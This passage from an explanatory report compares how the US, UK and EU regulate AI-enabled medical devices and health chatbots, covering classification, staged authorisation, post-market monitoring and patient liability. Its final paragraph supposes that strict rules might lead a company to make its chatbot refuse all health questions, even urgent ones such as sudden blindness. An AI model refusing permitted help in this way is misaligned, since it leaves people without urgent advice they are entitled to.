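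Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies other gaps in the FDA's paper. The paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices. It also doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require or how the two scales relate to the three existing device classes. Formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years after that.

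Meanwhile, the FDA decides case by case. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the agency cleared UpDoc, a product that uses an LLM under a clinician's supervision. The LLM handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions, so developers can check the decision rules in advance. A chatbot that works out the cause of a new symptom is a very different product, and UpDoc's clearance is weak evidence of how the FDA would judge one.

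### Britain's 44 recommendations

A British commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The MHRA had set it up a year earlier, with a hospital doctor, Alastair Denniston, as chair and a GP, Henrietta Hughes, as deputy. The commission's call for evidence found strong support for clinicians keeping control. Its main conclusion is that one assessment before sale is not enough for products that change often and perform differently from place to place.

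*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares one proposal, *staged authorisation*, to a learner driver's L-plates. A new system would start under close supervision and tight limits, and gain fuller authorisation as evidence built up. Utah's pilots follow a similar plan. A small first stage in Britain would leave the same uncertainty about rare harm as the pilots do.

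The commission also wants monitoring throughout a product's life, regular reports on performance, and a public tool for looking up safety problems with particular devices. The MHRA would get stronger powers, including the power to fine companies that break the rules. Many AI products are in Class I, the lowest-risk class, because their makers put them there without an outside check. According to HTN, the commission thinks some of these need more than self-registration before use.

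The recommendations on *shared responsibility* cover the period after a hospital or GP practice buys a tool. Contracts should state which safety controls the maker must supply and which the buyer must run, so that front-line staff don't end up responsible for problems they can't fix. The change would create more work for the NHS. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI. The number of NHS tools that already lack a safety case is a reason to doubt that it does.

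### What the government accepted

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. In practice it has agreed to a direction more than to a set of rules, and Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that no law changes immediately. The commitments vary in strength:

| Subject | What the government has promised | When |
|---|---|---|
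| Updates to AI devices | Draft guidance on changes that makers plan in advance | By December 2026 |
| Which software is a device, and in which class | A consultation, then new regulations | Consultation by spring 2027 |
| Delivery of all 44 recommendations | A plan with dates and responsibilities | By spring 2027 |
| Staged authorisation | To "explore" it | No date |
| Extra enforcement powers | To explore them | No date |

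MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives the first dates, and Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) describes the planned regulations and the commitment on enforcement. The MHRA is also opening a third round of its AI Airlock test programme to work out how to monitor products after release.

The consultation on what counts as a device probably matters most for chatbots. The MHRA plans to assess intended purpose by considering a product's functions, design and context as well as its maker's description. It also plans guidance on AI devices sold directly to consumers and on general-purpose models inside regulated products. These changes could mean that a chatbot giving triage advice under a disclaimer is regulated as a device. The same consultation will also consider exempting some software, so the rules could loosen elsewhere.

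A health bill would allow ministers to create a licensing system in which the MHRA assessed devices itself instead of relying on approved outside bodies, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). Later regulations would set out the details.

### The European Union

EU device law is stricter as written. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a decision could cause a serious decline in someone's health, and to class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible decline. Makers of software in class IIa or above must satisfy an independent *notified body* before selling it. Read literally, the rule would put a tool that triages headaches in class III, since wrong advice about a brain bleed can kill. Prof. Valmed,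 a German LLM tool that helps doctors with diagnosis and treatment, obtained a class IIb certificate through this process in 2025.

The AI Act adds a second set of duties for makers of *high-risk* AI systems, who must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and design for human oversight. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device that a notified body must assess, or if it is used to triage emergency patients. The article on oversight requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias.

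The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2027 for medical devices and 2 August 2026 for the separately listed systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than August 2028 and December 2027 respectively, because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. The European Parliament and the member states have since backed the later dates. A high-risk system already on sale by its start date is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, which could happen quickly for an LLM product.

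It isn't yet clear how all this applies to devices that combine fixed rules with AI. The Commission has consulted on guidelines for deciding what is high-risk, and the trade body MedTech Europe warned that these devices could face legal uncertainty, Arnold & Porter report. Combined designs, such as a chatbot with red-flag rules that override the model, are often safer, so unclear law could discourage a useful safeguard.

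### Who must show what, and when

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software for clinicians | Not a device if it passes four tests | A device if intended for diagnosis | A device, class IIa or higher |
| Diagnostic software for patients | Can't use that exemption, but the FDA leaves some symptom checkers alone | A device if intended for diagnosis | A device, class IIa or higher |
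| Who checks the evidence before sale | The FDA, for devices that need its permission | An approved body, or only the maker in Class I | A notified body |
| After sale | Makers report serious incidents; the FDA is considering more monitoring | Makers monitor and report; the government plans stronger checks | Makers monitor and report; the AI Act will add duties |
| General chatbot with no stated medical purpose | Usually outside device law | Usually outside, but under review | Usually outside device law |

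The three systems differ most on tools for clinicians. An American company doesn't have to show the FDA any evidence before selling an LLM that suggests diagnoses to doctors, if the software passes the four tests. In the EU, the same company would need a certificate first. All three have a similar gap for general chatbots, and the British government has the most definite plan to reconsider it.

### Liability for a missed diagnosis

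These rules decide what a company must do before and after a sale. Whether an injured patient gets compensation is a mostly separate and unsettled question. In the British commission's call for evidence, between 77% and 88% of each group of respondents thought the law on liability was insufficient or had significant gaps, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. A taskforce of senior lawyers has confirmed that an AI system is not a legal person in England and Wales, so a patient must claim against a person or an organisation.

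Even with someone to sue, a patient generally has to prove that the advice fell below a reasonable standard and that better advice would have changed the outcome. The second is hard to prove when a disease is often fatal anyway. If prompt treatment would have given a patient a 40% chance of avoiding disability, an English court would normally award nothing for the loss of that chance, because the patient would probably have been disabled even with prompt treatment.

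A new EU directive should make it easier to sue the maker of an AI tool. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so the maker can be liable for a defect without proof of negligence. Courts can also presume a defect when a case is too technical for the patient to prove. In the United States, liability depends largely on state law, so the American Medical Association's campaign over who pays for a faulty tool matters to doctors there.

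### The case for lighter and for stricter rules

Supporters of lighter rules argue that delay also harms patients. Denniston, in *The future regulation of AI in healthcare*, calls delay a potential harm and warns that small companies may not survive a long wait for approval. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, from the British technology trade body techUK, reports that two-thirds of industry respondents to the commission thought the current rules restricted innovation. techUK wants a fast route for low-risk tools and a full assessment for the rest. That would suit a tool that drafts letters, but it is harder to apply to symptom advice, because a chatbot's risk depends on the user's illness, and someone who asks about a cold may have meningitis.

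However, 73% of the commission's respondents did not think the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance, and 61% thought its requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. The evidence on chatbots supports these concerns in at least one respect, because harm from a chatbot is so hard to trace that the market and the courts are unlikely to correct a dangerous product quickly.

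Stricter rules can also backfire if they apply only to companies that say they offer medical advice. If a dedicated symptom checker needed an expensive trial and a general chatbot needed none, some companies would remove the word "symptom" from their advertising, and patients would move to the product with less evidence behind it. Regulating products by what they do, whatever their makers call them, would remove that incentive. But a company that had to prove its general chatbot safe for every illness might make it refuse all health questions, including urgent ones such as whether sudden blindness is just fatigue.
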